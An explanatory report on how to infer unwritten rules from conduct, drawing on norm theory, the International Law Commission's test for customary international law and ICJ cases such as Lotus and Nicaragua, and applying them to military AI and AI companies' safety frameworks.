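# Inferring the rules for AI from what states and AI companies do

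## Declared rules, habits and rules in practice

Norms for artificial intelligence (AI) are shared expectations about how states, armed forces and companies should develop and use it. Some are written in treaties, political declarations and company policies, though these texts often require things that nobody insists on. Others can be seen only in what these actors do and how they respond to one another. Lawyers, philosophers and social scientists have long tried to infer from a group's behavior which rules it actually follows, and most of the tools for doing this with AI come from them.

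Suppose that a road's posted speed limit is 65 miles per hour, most drivers do 75, and the police stop only cars going above 80. The limit of 65 is a declared rule, meaning a rule stated in a public text. Driving at 75 is a habit, which describes what drivers do but doesn't by itself require anything of them. The rule in practice is the rule that people follow and expect of each other, as shown by their conduct and their reactions to conduct. Here it is closer to 80. An observer couldn't find it just by reading the sign or just by measuring speeds, because traffic moving at 75 is consistent with a ceiling of 75, a ceiling of 80 or no ceiling at all. The observer also has to see how the police respond to different speeds, such as whether they ignore a driver at 78 and stop one at 85.

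Real American roads come close to this. For *Attitudes Toward Speeding*, Steinbach, McDonough and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 16,000 US drivers and held focus groups with 58. They found a common social threshold at about 10 mph over the limit, and drivers typically expected enforcement to begin at 10 to 12 mph over. That expectation had some basis. In 2005, an association of state traffic safety officials found that 42 states let drivers regularly exceed the limit before stopping them, as Fox News reported in *Most States Give Speeders 10 mph Cushion*.

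Fear of a fine explains a good deal of this. Avoiding a ticket is the top reason drivers give for slowing down, at 79%, according to AAA South Jersey's *New Research Finds Most Drivers Think Speeding is Normal*. But the drivers also judged what was fair. On an urban highway with a limit of 70, they counted a car as speeding from 78, and at slightly higher speeds they thought the police would be justified in stopping it, as the motoring site Carscoops reported from the same study. Drivers who only feared a fine would have no need to think it justified, so 80 seems to be a rule for them as well as a way to avoid a ticket. The rule on these roads also seems to include a minimum speed. Drivers often saw going slower than the surrounding traffic as a problem, and 49% agreed that keeping up with the flow was safer than obeying the limit, so a motorist who keeps exactly to the declared rule can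 draw disapproval.

### What people expect, and what they think others expect

In *Diagnosing Norms*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2017) makes these distinctions exact with a definition based on two kinds of expectation. Empirical expectations are beliefs about what other people will do, and normative expectations are beliefs about what other people think one ought to do. Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow on condition that they believe both that most people in their reference network follow it and that most people in that network think they ought to follow it. The reference network is whoever matters to the choice, which may be neighbours or relatives in a village thousands of miles away.

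Normative expectations are beliefs about what other people believe, so a norm can survive without much private support. In an earlier statement of the theory, *The Rules We Live By* (2006), Bicchieri describes women who dislike wearing a veil but assume that every other woman wears hers out of conviction. Each woman thinks that she alone has doubts, and complies because of what the others seem to want.

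That earlier work also defines a social norm formally. A rule *R* for a type of situation *S* is a social norm in a population *P* if a large enough part of *P* consists of conditional followers. A conditional follower knows that *R* exists and applies in *S*, and prefers to conform to it in *S* provided that they believe (a) that enough of *P* conforms and (b) that enough of *P* expects them to conform, and may punish or reward them accordingly. The population actually follows the norm only if enough of the conditional followers believe that (a) and (b) hold.

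Under the formal version, a norm always belongs to some population, so a rule inferred from conduct may hold only among one group of allied states or a few companies. A norm can also exist when nobody visibly obeys it. Bicchieri's example is the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied. They mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt, and they hunted alone and in secret to avoid sharing the meat. These efforts to escape a rule of reciprocity make sense only if the rule existed.

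Researchers can measure such expectations in ordinary people by asking about them. A better method is to tell one group in an experiment how earlier participants behaved, tell a second group nothing, and compare what the two groups do. Nobody can run that experiment on ministries of defence. The definition also concerns individuals, so applying it to a state or a firm requires the assumption, though a reasonable one, that the officials who decide for it can be treated as people with expectations of their own.

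For states and companies, then, much of the evidence for a rule has to come from how others react when it is broken. Reactions are decent evidence of what people think others ought to do, because a breach of a real norm tends to bring anything from mild displeasure to severe punishment. Ignoring advice does not have this effect. Friends may think that someone ought to diet, but they will not punish a second helping. Reactions can also show that a rule exists without the help of a statute. In an experiment that Bicchieri recounts, the psychologist Stanley Milgram provoked reactions by having students push into queues for tickets. More often than not, the people waiting objected with a glare, a complaint or a shove.

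### Habits, conventions and laws

A pattern of behaviour is a habit, however uniform it looks, if people would continue it even after everyone else stopped. For example, people carry umbrellas in the rain whatever their neighbours do. *Diagnosing Norms* calls this kind of pattern a custom, but this report uses "habit" because international lawyers use "custom" for a kind of binding law.

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished habits from social rules slightly differently, and his version suits an outside observer better because it relies on things that can be seen and heard. Shapiro's *What Is the Internal Point of View?* explains that Hart saw both as regularities of behaviour. With a social rule, though, members of the group also criticise deviations, treat that criticism as legitimate, and regard the pattern as a common standard. One sign that they think the criticism legitimate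 is that nobody rebukes the critic. Hart did not require them to find the rule morally good. They may accept it out of long-term self-interest, from tradition, or because they wish to do as others do. This matters especially for states, which rarely act against their interests, because a government can gain from a rule and still accept it as a rule.

Imitation can also be mistaken for a norm. Bicchieri gives the example of portfolio managers, who make similar choices because a loss looks less bad when everyone has suffered it. Their conduct depends on what they expect others to do, but no one thinks a manager has a duty to copy the others. Similarly, if several armies bought the same type of drone because their rivals had it, their consistent behavior would not show that they had a duty to buy it.

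A convention solves a coordination problem. It hardly matters whether a country drives on the left or the right as long as everyone does the same, and once the choice is made, people follow it out of self-interest. Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right on 3 September 1967, and the change went smoothly because no one wanted to drive on a different side from everyone else.

Social norms are usually harder to follow, because they require people to pass up an advantage. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, shows this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, second best when both cooperate, third best when both defect, and worst by cooperating alone. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get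 their third-best result. Under a norm of cooperation, mutual cooperation becomes the best outcome, and defecting against a cooperator drops from best to third best because of the sanctions that follow. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each player expects of the other. Two armed forces face the same structure if both would like to keep a human check on their strikes but each would gain by being the only one to drop it. A norm between them could break down quickly once either began to doubt the other.

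Bicchieri describes a legal norm as an explicit rule that the state formally establishes, with stated subjects, duties and penalties, while social norms are often unspoken and have no clear starting date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law* explains that, on Hart's view, a norm is legal because of a set of higher-order rules that officials accept. The limit of 65 is law because the proper body adopted it in the proper way. The tolerance up to 80 is not law, even if every driver and every officer respects it, because no such body adopted it.

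Obedience also doesn't prove that a law affects behavior. In *Sometimes a Great Notion*, Glennon (2003), a professor of international law, imagines a city council that orders residents to brush their teeth every day. Most of them comply, but most were already brushing daily before the order. Glennon makes the same point about states, whose motives are nearly always mixed.

### Why AI raises the question

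AI companies, or labs, are firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable general AI models. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system is software that gathers and ranks information, including possible targets, for a human who decides. The two differ in who takes the last step, but the difference can be small. In some air defence systems, a person must approve an attack on a target the system proposes and may have as little as ten seconds to do so, according to the political scientist Ingvild Bode, interviewed in *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (Ruigrok, 2026).

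There are many declared rules for military AI. *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Afina and Paoli, 2025) describes governance efforts as "mushrooming" at the international, regional and national levels, and *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (Sweijs and Romansky, 2024) calls the field a "crowded landscape". But the texts are too general. For example, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, a blueprint from a 2024 summit, affirms that states must develop and use AI applications in accordance with international law and stresses the importance of national strategies and principles, positions that few governments would object to.

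Declared rules are also vague about human control, the degree to which people understand, direct and can stop a use of force. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) compares several texts on the subject. Principles from a United Nations expert group refer to the quality of "human-machine interaction", a 2023 summit text calls for "human oversight", and a US declaration calls for senior officials to oversee military AI "effectively and appropriately". None of these phrases specifies how much control is enough. Bode argues, however, that decades of designing and using weapons have already given human control much of its meaning in practice.

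Military use of AI has moved faster than debate about it. When Bode's project began in 2020, the subject still sounded a little like science fiction, but by April 2026 Bode could point to reports of AI in the wars in Ukraine and involving Iran. Other weapons, including landmines, also spread before diplomats addressed them. Much of the conduct that would reveal the rules for military AI is classified, so an observer may have only a manufacturer's brochure, a few informal conversations and the reports that come out after something has gone badly wrong.

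Private companies complicate matters further. Sweijs and Romansky list several obstacles to norms in this field, including the variety of actors involved over the life of an AI system, the difficulty of identifying military uses, and the belief that AI is crucial to a competitive advantage. Companies hold much of the capability, so their own policies can work as rules for governments that want to buy it. Bode told Ruigrok that pressure is increasing in the United States on companies that try to draw red lines on the use of their technology in war. Companies also make promises about their own research in safety frameworks, which are published policies on the dangerous abilities they test for and what they do if they find them. A safety framework is a declared rule, so whether a company follows it has to be judged from its conduct.

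### Whether a rule exists, and whether it is law

Anyone who infers rules from conduct must therefore establish whether a shared rule exists and, if it does, whether it is law. A shared rule is not necessarily law. For example, drivers and police may agree completely that driving at 75 is fine, but a driver ticketed for going 72 has still broken the law.

The second question is harder to answer for relations between states, because much of international law is unwritten. *A State Preferences Account of Customary International Law Adjudication* (Bradley, 2014) describes the standard account, in which customary international law arises from widespread and consistent practice that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation. Bradley thinks this account has serious evidentiary and conceptual problems, which critics have increasingly raised.

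The terms used in the field can obscure the difference between a shared rule and a binding one. Bode classes voluntary commitments, such as political declarations, as "soft" legal norms, and so describes an explicit commitment to human control as a soft legal norm that also has roots in binding law. This usage is reasonable, but a voluntary declaration does not by itself bind anyone in law, and a reader who overlooks the word "soft" will overestimate what the evidence shows.

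If the leading labs came to expect one another to run safety tests before each release, and criticised a rival that skipped them, a norm would exist among those labs. That norm would not create a legal duty for governments, or for the labs unless a statute or contract imposed one. Governments can also sincerely condemn a weapon as reckless without believing that any law forbids it.

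## How international lawyers identify unwritten law

States have no common legislature, so lawyers identify the unwritten rules that bind them by asking whether states themselves have accepted those rules as law. The statute of the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that decides disputes between states, requires the judges to apply "international custom, as evidence of a general practice accepted as law". That wording is about a century old and contains both parts of the test that lawyers still use. States must generally follow the practice, and they must accept it as a matter of legal right or obligation. Lawyers call this acceptance *opinio juris*.

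The fullest guide to the test comes from the International Law Commission, a UN body of independent legal experts. It took up the subject in 2012, with Michael Wood as special rapporteur, and finished in 2018 with sixteen short conclusions and a long commentary. The General Assembly took note of the conclusions on 20 December 2018, according to the Commission's project summary, *Identification of customary international law*, but this did not make them law. In governments' replies to an earlier draft, collected under the same title, *Identification of customary international law* (2018), New Zealand called the conclusions a useful practical guide without normative character, and the United States objected that some of them went beyond existing law. The basic two-part test still had wide support, including from the United States.

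Under Conclusion 2 of the official text annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2018), the test for unwritten law is "whether there is a general practice that is accepted as law". The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) explains that both parts are necessary, because a widespread practice that is not accepted as law is only a usage, and a belief about the law without practice behind it is "mere aspiration". Conclusion 3 adds that "each of the two constituent elements is to be separately ascertained", so a lawyer who has found a perfectly uniform practice still has to look for evidence that states accept it as law.

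### Whose conduct counts, and in what form

Conclusion 4 refers primarily to the practice of states. The practice of international organisations also counts in some cases, most clearly when their members have given them exclusive powers, as the European Union's members have in certain areas. Under conclusion 5, state practice includes the conduct of every branch of government, so court judgments and statutes qualify, as do naval patrols. Other states must know of the conduct, so a secret programme does not count until someone reveals it.

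Practice can consist of acts, words or inaction. Acts include moving troops and deploying certain weapons. The International Law Commission regards it as generally accepted that words alone, such as a diplomatic protest, can be practice, though some lawyers have argued that only deeds should count. The Commission's Conclusion 6 sets no fixed ranking among these forms, but context can give one instance more weight than another. For example, a considered statement by a senior minister usually counts for more than a junior official's casual remark.

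Inaction counts only if the state was conscious of refraining, and an observer can't simply assume that it was. For example, a government has refrained if it considered prosecuting a visiting foreign official and decided against it, but not if it never heard of the visit.

Under conclusion 4, the conduct of companies cannot form or express custom. The Commission lists transnational corporations among the excluded actors, along with campaign groups, private individuals and armed groups. If every leading AI company refused for twenty years to let its models select targets, the refusal would create no customary rule, even if the companies sincerely believed that the law required it.

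Companies' conduct can still matter indirectly, because it can prompt states to act or provide a record of what states did. The Commission considers private acts relevant "only to the extent that States have endorsed or reacted to them". If several governments wrote the companies' refusal into their procurement laws, or protested when a foreign firm abandoned it, those laws and protests would be state practice. A government's dealings with the firms would also count, since the Commission treats a state's commercial activities and its administrative guidance to the private sector as state conduct. A firm's acts can themselves be state conduct if the law gives the firm governmental powers and it is using them at the time, as a private company might when running a prison.

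### From one state's record to a general practice

States often contradict themselves. Conclusion 7 therefore requires all of a state's available practice to be considered together. Where that practice varies, its weight "may, depending on the circumstances, be reduced". Greece is the Commission's main example. Greece's supreme court once held that a foreign state had no immunity from lawsuits over certain acts of its armed forces during a war. But a special supreme court later took the opposite position, the government refused to enforce the first judgment and defended that refusal before the European Court of Human Rights, and the supreme court itself changed its position. When Italy relied on the first judgment in a dispute with Germany, the International Court of Justice concluded that Greek practice as a whole contradicted Italy's argument.

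A few inconsistencies in a state's practice don't always matter. In a 1951 case about Norwegian fishing waters, the International Court of Justice thought some contradictions in Norway's record were easy to understand, given the long period and varied conditions. A central government's practice also usually counts for more than a province's, and a lower court's disagreement is unlikely to weaken a higher court's position.

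Lawyers then look at practice across states, which Conclusion 8 requires to be "sufficiently widespread and representative, as well as consistent". There is no minimum number of states, because the amount of practice needed depends on how often a situation arises. All states conduct diplomacy, so a rule about diplomats may need a lot of practice to support it, while a rule about a rare event may need less. Not every state has to take part, but those that do should include states that had the chance to apply the rule.

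The problem in the Asylum case between Colombia and Peru (International Court of Justice, 1950) was consistency. Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, a Peruvian politician accused of military rebellion, had taken refuge in Colombia's embassy in Lima in January 1949. Treaties allowed asylum for political offences but not for common crimes. Colombia claimed that it could decide alone which kind of offence this was, and that its decision would bind Peru. It relied partly on a Latin American regional custom.

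The judges required Colombia to prove that custom. Colombia pointed to extradition treaties, which concerned a different matter, and to asylum conventions, several of which contained no such rule. Peru had ratified neither the 1933 convention, which no more than eleven states had ratified, nor the 1939 convention, which only two had. Colombia also cited many cases in which an embassy had granted asylum and the local government had respected it. But it had not shown that the embassy's state had claimed the power to classify the offence on its own, or that the local government had accepted this as a duty. The judges found "so much uncertainty and contradiction, so much fluctuation and discrepancy" that they could not identify any constant and uniform usage. They added that even if some Latin American states had such a custom, Peru had rejected it by declining to ratify the 1933 and 1939 conventions.

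Colombia's case also failed because it used evidence of a general practice to support a much narrower rule. States plainly had a practice of granting asylum, but most of the examples did not address the disputed rule. The same mistake is easy to make whenever a general pattern is well documented and the particular rule is not.

### Fifteen boundaries in the sea

The International Court of Justice (1969) set a demanding standard in the North Sea Continental Shelf cases. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed with West Germany by equidistance, meaning that every point on a boundary would be equally far from the nearest points of the two coasts. West Germany's coast curves inward between the other two, so this method would have left it a small share. A 1958 convention prescribed equidistance where the states had no agreement and there were no special circumstances, but West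 Germany was not a party to it. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that equidistance had become customary law and so bound West Germany even though it had not joined the convention.

For a treaty rule to become custom within a short time, the judges held, practice must be "both extensive and virtually uniform", including the practice of states whose interests are specially affected. It must also show a general recognition that a legal obligation is involved. The parties cited some fifteen boundaries that states had drawn, or planned to draw, by equidistance. The judges discounted them for several reasons:

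- Over half the states concerned were parties to the convention or soon became parties, so they were presumably just applying the treaty.
- Nobody knew why the other states had chosen equidistance, and there was "not a shred of evidence" that they thought custom required it.
- Almost all the boundaries ran between coasts facing each other, where equidistance distorts much less than it does between neighbours on the same coast.

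The fifteen boundaries were also a very small share of those that states might need to draw. The judges therefore found no customary rule, and West Germany did not have to accept equidistance.

Specially affected states are those particularly involved in the activity or most likely to be concerned by the rule. For a rule about navigation, the International Law Commission would look to coastal states and the states where ships are registered. For foreign investment, it would look to the countries that export capital and those that receive it. The Commission insists that the term does not refer to a state's relative power, and the investment example supports this by including the countries that receive capital. By the same reasoning, a rule about armed drones would specially affect the countries where drones strike as well as those that fly them.

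The requirement can still favour powerful states, since they more often have large navies or advanced weapons. In comments to the International Law Commission, the United States stressed that practice must generally be extensive and virtually uniform among specially affected states too. So if a few states carry out nearly all of an activity, a split among them can prevent a custom from forming, even when a hundred other governments agree.

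The convention on the continental shelf had been in force for less than five years when the judges ruled in 1969, but they held that a short period "is not necessarily, or of itself, a bar" to a new customary rule. Conclusion 8 is firmer, stating that "no particular duration is required". Time is mostly a proxy for consistency and repetition, which the legal scholar Hugh Thirlway considers most important (quoted in Wood, 2014, *Second report on identification of customary international law*). If an issue comes up every week and states always handle it in the same way, a pattern can become clear quickly, whereas the same amount of evidence takes much longer to gather for an issue that comes up once a decade.

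Some time must still pass. The Commission rejects "instant custom", and Wood cites an argument that states need enough time to resist a rule before their inaction can bind them. Judges have disagreed about how much duration matters. Manfred Lachs, a dissenting judge in 1969, thought that faster social and technological change required the law to develop faster. Forty years later, Judge Bernardo Sepúlveda-Amor called time an important element and objected to finding that a customary right had formed in a short time. The Commission's position is still better supported, because the 1969 judgment expressly left room for rapid change.

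### Practice without a sense of duty

States can follow a settled practice for reasons that have nothing to do with law. Governments roll out red carpets for visiting heads of state, for example, but none of them thinks the law requires it. Conclusion 9 therefore requires that states undertake the practice "with a sense of legal right or obligation". Wood describes this as the internal point of view, Hart's term for the attitude of people who treat a pattern as a standard. For custom, states must treat the pattern as a legal standard, and acting out of courtesy, morality or political convenience is not enough.

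The classic example is the Lotus case of 1927. On 2 August 1926 a French steamship, the Lotus, collided on the high seas with a Turkish one, the Boz-Kourt, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the Lotus reached Istanbul, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch, Lieutenant Demons. France argued before the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, that only the state whose flag a ship flies may prosecute its crew over a collision. Criminal courts rarely dealt with collisions, and France inferred from this that only flag states prosecuted and that other states had tacitly consented to leave such cases to them.

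The judges did not accept the inference. Even if France had described the facts correctly, they would show only that states had often abstained from prosecuting, not that they "recognized themselves as being obliged to do so". A government might leave a case alone because the witnesses had sailed home or because nobody asked it to act. The French and German governments had also apparently not protested when Italian and Belgian courts took criminal proceedings over earlier collisions, which would be odd if they thought the proceedings illegal. The judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

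In 1969 the International Court of Justice applied this reasoning to acts as well as abstentions. States might have used equidistance for many reasons, including its convenience and the definite answer it gave. The judges added that even many more examples would not, by themselves, have established acceptance as law.

In 1950, the International Court of Justice had rejected another of Colombia's arguments for a similar reason. Embassies that sheltered a refugee commonly asked at once for a safe-conduct, a guarantee that the person could leave the country unharmed, and governments often granted it. The court thought this practice obviously arose because the ambassador did not want a long-term guest and the government was often glad to see an opponent leave. Since both sides wanted the same result, the practice was no evidence that the law obliged a government to grant a safe-conduct.

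The International Law Commission considers conduct more likely to reflect acceptance as law when it goes against a state's clear interests or significantly burdens the state. Suppose Turkey had badly wanted to try Lieutenant Demons and had evidence against him, but released him to France. Convenience could not explain the release, so a sense of legal duty would become a more likely explanation, though Turkey might instead have feared French retaliation or wanted a favour in return. The evidence for a sense of legal duty would be much stronger if the Turkish foreign minister had also announced that international law required the release.

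Statements of this kind are the clearest evidence of acceptance as law. Other evidence includes government legal opinions, military manuals and diplomatic protests that call an act unlawful. If a government follows a pattern while declaring that no rule requires it, its practice can lose its value as evidence. Compliance with a treaty shows little by itself, because the treaty already requires it. The conduct of states outside the treaty is better evidence, and so is the way the treaty's parties treat those states.

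If one state claims a right, the observer also has to consider whether the states in a position to react regard the claim as lawful. The Commission looks for broad and representative acceptance with little or no objection, but does not require every state to agree.

A single document can be evidence for both parts of the test. When a national court rules that a foreign state has immunity, the judgment is an instance of practice, and its reasoning may show that the judges thought international law required the result. The Commission allows lawyers to use the judgment as evidence for both parts, as long as they examine it separately for each. Otherwise a lawyer could infer the judges' belief from the existence of the judgment alone, the kind of inference the court rejected in the Lotus case.

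### How can states believe in a law that does not exist yet?

The requirement of acceptance as law seems to make new customary law impossible. Suppose no law requires a certain practice in 2030, but customary law requires it by 2040. For that law to form, states must have followed the practice in the years between, believing that the law required it. But in 2031 the law did not require it. If the first states to follow the practice believed that it did, they were mistaken, and the new law grew out of an error. If they did not believe this, their conduct was mere usage, and the law could not begin to form. Wood calls this the "vicious cycle argument", and scholars have debated it for generations.

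The international lawyer Bin Cheng rejected this objection because states both make international law and are subject to it. In a national legal system, by contrast, someone else makes the statutes, so citizens who believe in a nonexistent statute are wrong. For Cheng, *opinio juris* is "what the subject/law-maker at any given moment accepts as law", so it need not be a belief about a rule that already exists.

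The history of the continental shelf fits this reply well. In 1945 President Truman proclaimed that the United States regarded the resources of the shelf off its coasts as its own. No settled rule gave it that right, but the proclamation was a claim that other states could accept or reject, not necessarily a mistake about existing law. Many states made similar claims. In the same 1969 judgment that rejected equidistance, the judges noted that by 1958 states regarded the basic rights of coastal states over the shelf as established or at least emerging custom.

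Cheng's reply is less helpful when the first states to act make no legal claim, perhaps because they just find a practice useful. It then helps to separate a rule's early formation from its later identification. Wood attributes many of the difficulties to confusing the two, and accepts that states may well have social or economic motives, especially when a practice is new. Acceptance as law can come later, once states start to treat departures as unlawful. Thirlway similarly describes the required opinion as a belief that the law is, "or is becoming", such as to require or authorise the act. On this reading, the first states need not have believed anything false, but it is hard to say exactly when the rule became law.

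Other scholars replace belief with consent. If states agree to a rule through their conduct, they don't need to believe it already exists. This avoids the circularity, but makes it harder to explain why custom binds states that never took part in the practice. The word "accepted" in the court's statute can cover both views, and international judges have used the language of both belief and will without choosing between them.

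The legal scholar Anthony D'Amato raised a related objection, that states can't believe anything and that it is an "anthropomorphic fallacy" to think otherwise. Cheng answered that if states can act, and even act illegally, through their officials, there is no reason they can't also think through them. Courts routinely infer the intentions of legislatures and of parties to contracts from what they said and did. Michael Akehurst, another scholar of custom, preferred to look for statements of belief rather than try to establish what states actually believed. This makes the evidence easier to find, but it also gives weight to statements that governments privately disbelieve.

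Wood observes that these theoretical problems have rarely stopped anyone from applying the test. The circularity objection therefore matters less to an observer, though this does not refute it. An observer usually needs to know whether states accept a rule now and can leave open when it became law.

### Can strong evidence of one element make up for the other?

Frederic Kirgis, an American law professor, proposed in 1987 that state practice and *opinio juris* (acceptance of the practice as law) could substitute for each other on a sliding scale. Very frequent and consistent practice establishes a rule with little or no separate evidence of acceptance, unless something shows that states had other motives. As practice becomes rarer or less consistent, the evidence of acceptance has to become stronger, and very clear acceptance can establish a rule with little or no practice. Kirgis thought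 judges would make this substitution more readily when the conduct at issue was destabilising or morally repugnant, such as aggression or the violation of basic human rights.

The theory was partly meant to explain a 1986 judgment in which the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken customary law by using force against Nicaragua. The judges relied heavily on states' support for UN resolutions against the use of force and examined rather little of what states had actually done. This fits Kirgis's scale, because the rule concerned one of the gravest matters in international law.

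Anthea Roberts, also a professor of international law, offered a different solution in 2001. Roberts distinguished traditional custom, which lawyers build up from many instances of practice, from modern custom, which they derive mainly from statements such as treaties and General Assembly resolutions. Her method for reconciling them borrows from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A lawyer first asks which possible rules fit the practice and statements well enough to be eligible. If more than one does, the lawyer chooses the interpretation that is best in substance, taking moral considerations into account, and may move back and forth between fit and substance before settling on one. Moral gravity changes how much evidence a rule needs on Kirgis's scale, and in Roberts's method it also helps to determine what the rule is.

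The International Law Commission rejects theories that emphasise one element over the other or leave one out, saying that neither states nor courts have adopted them. The older judgments support it. In 1969 the judges said that even many more examples of equidistance would not have been enough, which counts against the idea that abundant practice can establish a rule almost alone. A supporter of Kirgis could answer that states in that case had other obvious motives, which the sliding scale allows for. The 1986 judgment fits the Commission's position less well, because the judges affirmed the two-element test but offered little evidence of practice.

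Although the Commission insists on two separate inquiries, its method also allows some flexibility. It permits cautious deduction from broader rules that are already customary. For prohibitions, it accepts that inaction may be almost all there is to observe, so the case for a rule will probably depend on whether states regard the inaction as legally required. When the Commission debated the subject in 2013, members recognised that the relative weight of the two elements may vary with the circumstances, but they did not accept that either could be given no weight.

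The approaches often reach the same conclusion, as they do on torture. Nearly all governments condemn torture and many have used it, but none of the three approaches has to count each act of torture as evidence against the ban. Kirgis could rely on the strength of the condemnation and the gravity of the conduct, and Roberts on the moral substance of the ban. A lawyer using the Commission's method would count as practice the statutes that criminalise torture, the court decisions that punish it and the denials by governments accused of it.

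A newly invented weapon is a harder case, because there may be many declarations about it but hardly any laws, judgments or battlefield decisions. Under the sliding scale, declarations that were clear enough and expressed enough alarm might make a ban binding. Under the Commission's test, they would remain an aspiration until states' practice supported them. Governments and courts say they apply the Commission's test, so a finding of law that depends on the sliding scale is best read as a prediction of what a sympathetic judge might hold.

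## What breaches, excuses, silence and secrecy reveal

Governments often break rules they accept, and sometimes they break an old rule because they want a new one. The act can look the same in both cases, so an observer has to follow what happens afterwards.

Just Security's *The costs of covertness (international law edition)* reprints an example from Alexandra Perina, a US State Department lawyer. A strike in East Africa kills someone with ties to a terrorist group. Some reports speculate that the United States was responsible, and American officials answer "no comment". Other sources blame local rivals working for a different foreign government. Human rights groups and academics denounce the strike as unlawful, but nobody establishes who carried it out or offers a justification.

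The main rule here is Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which bars states from using force against one another's territory or political independence. States may use force in self-defence against an armed attack. If the strike had stayed completely secret, an outside observer would have learned nothing from it about this rule. Once the strike is public, the observer can look at what the responsible government says and how other governments respond.

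### Denials, excuses and claims of right

The government might deny the strike. The International Law Commission accepts that a customary rule can survive breaches, particularly when the state concerned denies the violation or expresses support for the rule. A denial suggests that the government expects trouble from admitting the act, but doesn't identify the rule or even show that the government has one in mind. *Publicity in International Law-Making* (2020), by the legal scholar Marie Aronsson-Storrier, gives several other reasons for concealment, such as operational strategy or a wish to protect a trade relationship.

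An excuse is more informative than the breach alone because it has to refer to a rule. If a government says it used force in self-defence, it concedes that it needed a justification. The International Court of Justice used this reasoning in its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua's case against the United States, which had supported the contra rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The judges had to decide whether customary law could prohibit force and intervention even though states often resorted to both.

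They thought it enough that states generally followed the rule and generally treated departures from it as breaches, "not as indications of the recognition of a new rule". If a state appears to break a rule but defends itself by an exception within that rule, its defence serves "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule", even if the excuse is a bad one.

The United States claimed collective self-defence, saying that it was helping El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica to resist Nicaraguan aggression. By relying on an exception to the ban, it accepted the ban itself. When the judges examined this excuse, they found that arms had passed intermittently through Nicaragua to rebels in El Salvador until early 1981, but they had too little evidence of any significant flow after that. They also held that a state may act in collective self-defence only if the victim declares that it has been attacked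 and asks for help. The United States said that all three countries had asked, but gave no dates.

The ban would have been more likely to change if states had claimed a new right. States had recently intervened several times on behalf of rebels, and the judges considered whether this reflected a general right to support an opposition whose cause seemed worthy. They accepted that the law might begin to change if a state relied on a novel right and other states agreed in principle, but no state had done this. American officials had sometimes justified interventions by a country's ideology or the size of its arsenal, which the judges took as statements of policy rather than claims about the law. Nicaragua had often expressed solidarity with the opposition in El Salvador, but it had not claimed a legal right to intervene either. The court said it had no authority to "ascribe to States legal views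 which they do not themselves advance", and found that there was no general right to intervene in support of an opposition.

For example, a driver stopped at 85 who says that a passenger needs a hospital accepts that there is a limit, while one who says that 85 is a proper speed is challenging it. If the police come to agree with the second driver, the rule in practice changes.

A government's excuse can be evidence for the rule it has broken even if the excuse is a lie. Suppose officials ordered the East African strike out of revenge but called it self-defence. They chose that excuse for an audience, so it still shows what they think other governments will accept. In Bicchieri's terms, it is evidence of a normative expectation. But an insincere excuse doesn't show that the government would follow the rule unobserved, so it is a poor guide to what that government does in secret.

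The 1986 judgment suggests one way to check sincerity. The Charter requires a state that uses force in self-defence to report this immediately to the UN Security Council. Customary law has no such requirement, but the judges thought that a failure to report could help show whether the state was itself convinced it was acting in self-defence.

A greater weakness in the court's reasoning is that excuses can preserve a rule while changing its content. If governments describe every strike as self-defence, and stretch the term to cover threats that may be years away, the ban on force survives but forbids much less. An observer therefore needs to record how broad the excuse was and whether other governments accepted it. The court itself required practice to confirm the rule, even though both sides in the case agreed that custom banned the use of force.

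### Protest, punishment and imitation

Open protest is the clearest sign that other states see an act as a breach. After Russia invaded Ukraine and vetoed a Security Council resolution about it, the UN General Assembly voted on 2 March 2022 to deplore the aggression as a violation of Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which bans the use of force. The vote was 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions and 12 states absent, according to O'Connell (2025). Because the resolution cited the article, the vote is good evidence that the 141 regarded the ban as law. The abstentions and absences are harder to interpret. A government may accept the ban but abstain because it depends on Russian trade or thinks condemnation is useless.

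If governments had only called the invasion cruel or reckless, their protests would have been evidence of a norm but not of a law. States also sacrifice little by protesting. They usually have to give something up to impose sanctions, so sanctions are better evidence that they care about the rule, though a rival may just want an excuse to impose them. An observer learns more when a government punishes an ally for something it also condemns in its enemies.

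Other governments may also carry out similar strikes. If they openly argue that the law permits them, they support a new rule. If they plead self-defence, they support the existing ban, perhaps with a wider exception. If they keep the strikes secret, they show only that they find them useful and think they can get away with them.

### When silence counts as acceptance

Governments don't respond publicly to most of what other governments do. Lawyers call silence "acquiescence" when it counts as acceptance. Under the Commission's conclusion 10(3), a failure to react over time may be evidence of acceptance as law, but only if the situation called for a reaction and the silent states were able to give one.

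Circumstances usually call for a reaction when the act harms the silent state's rights or interests. To be in a position to react, the state must have known of the act, or the act must have been so widely publicized that others can assume it knew. The state must also have had enough time and ability to respond. The Commission adds that a state may have other reasons for not reacting.

The government of the country where the missile landed has an obvious reason to object. If it knows who fired the missile and says nothing for years, its silence is decent evidence that it considers the strike lawful. Silence from a distant country with no stake is much weaker evidence. But even the local government may be silent for another reason. If it privately agreed to the strike, for example, its silence has no bearing on whether a state may strike without permission.

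A conciliatory letter can mislead in the same way. In a dispute between France and the United States over American legal privileges in Morocco, the International Court of Justice found isolated phrases in the diplomatic correspondence that looked like acknowledgments of the American claims. The court gave them little weight because the correspondence as a whole showed that both governments were looking for a compromise and neither meant to concede its legal position.

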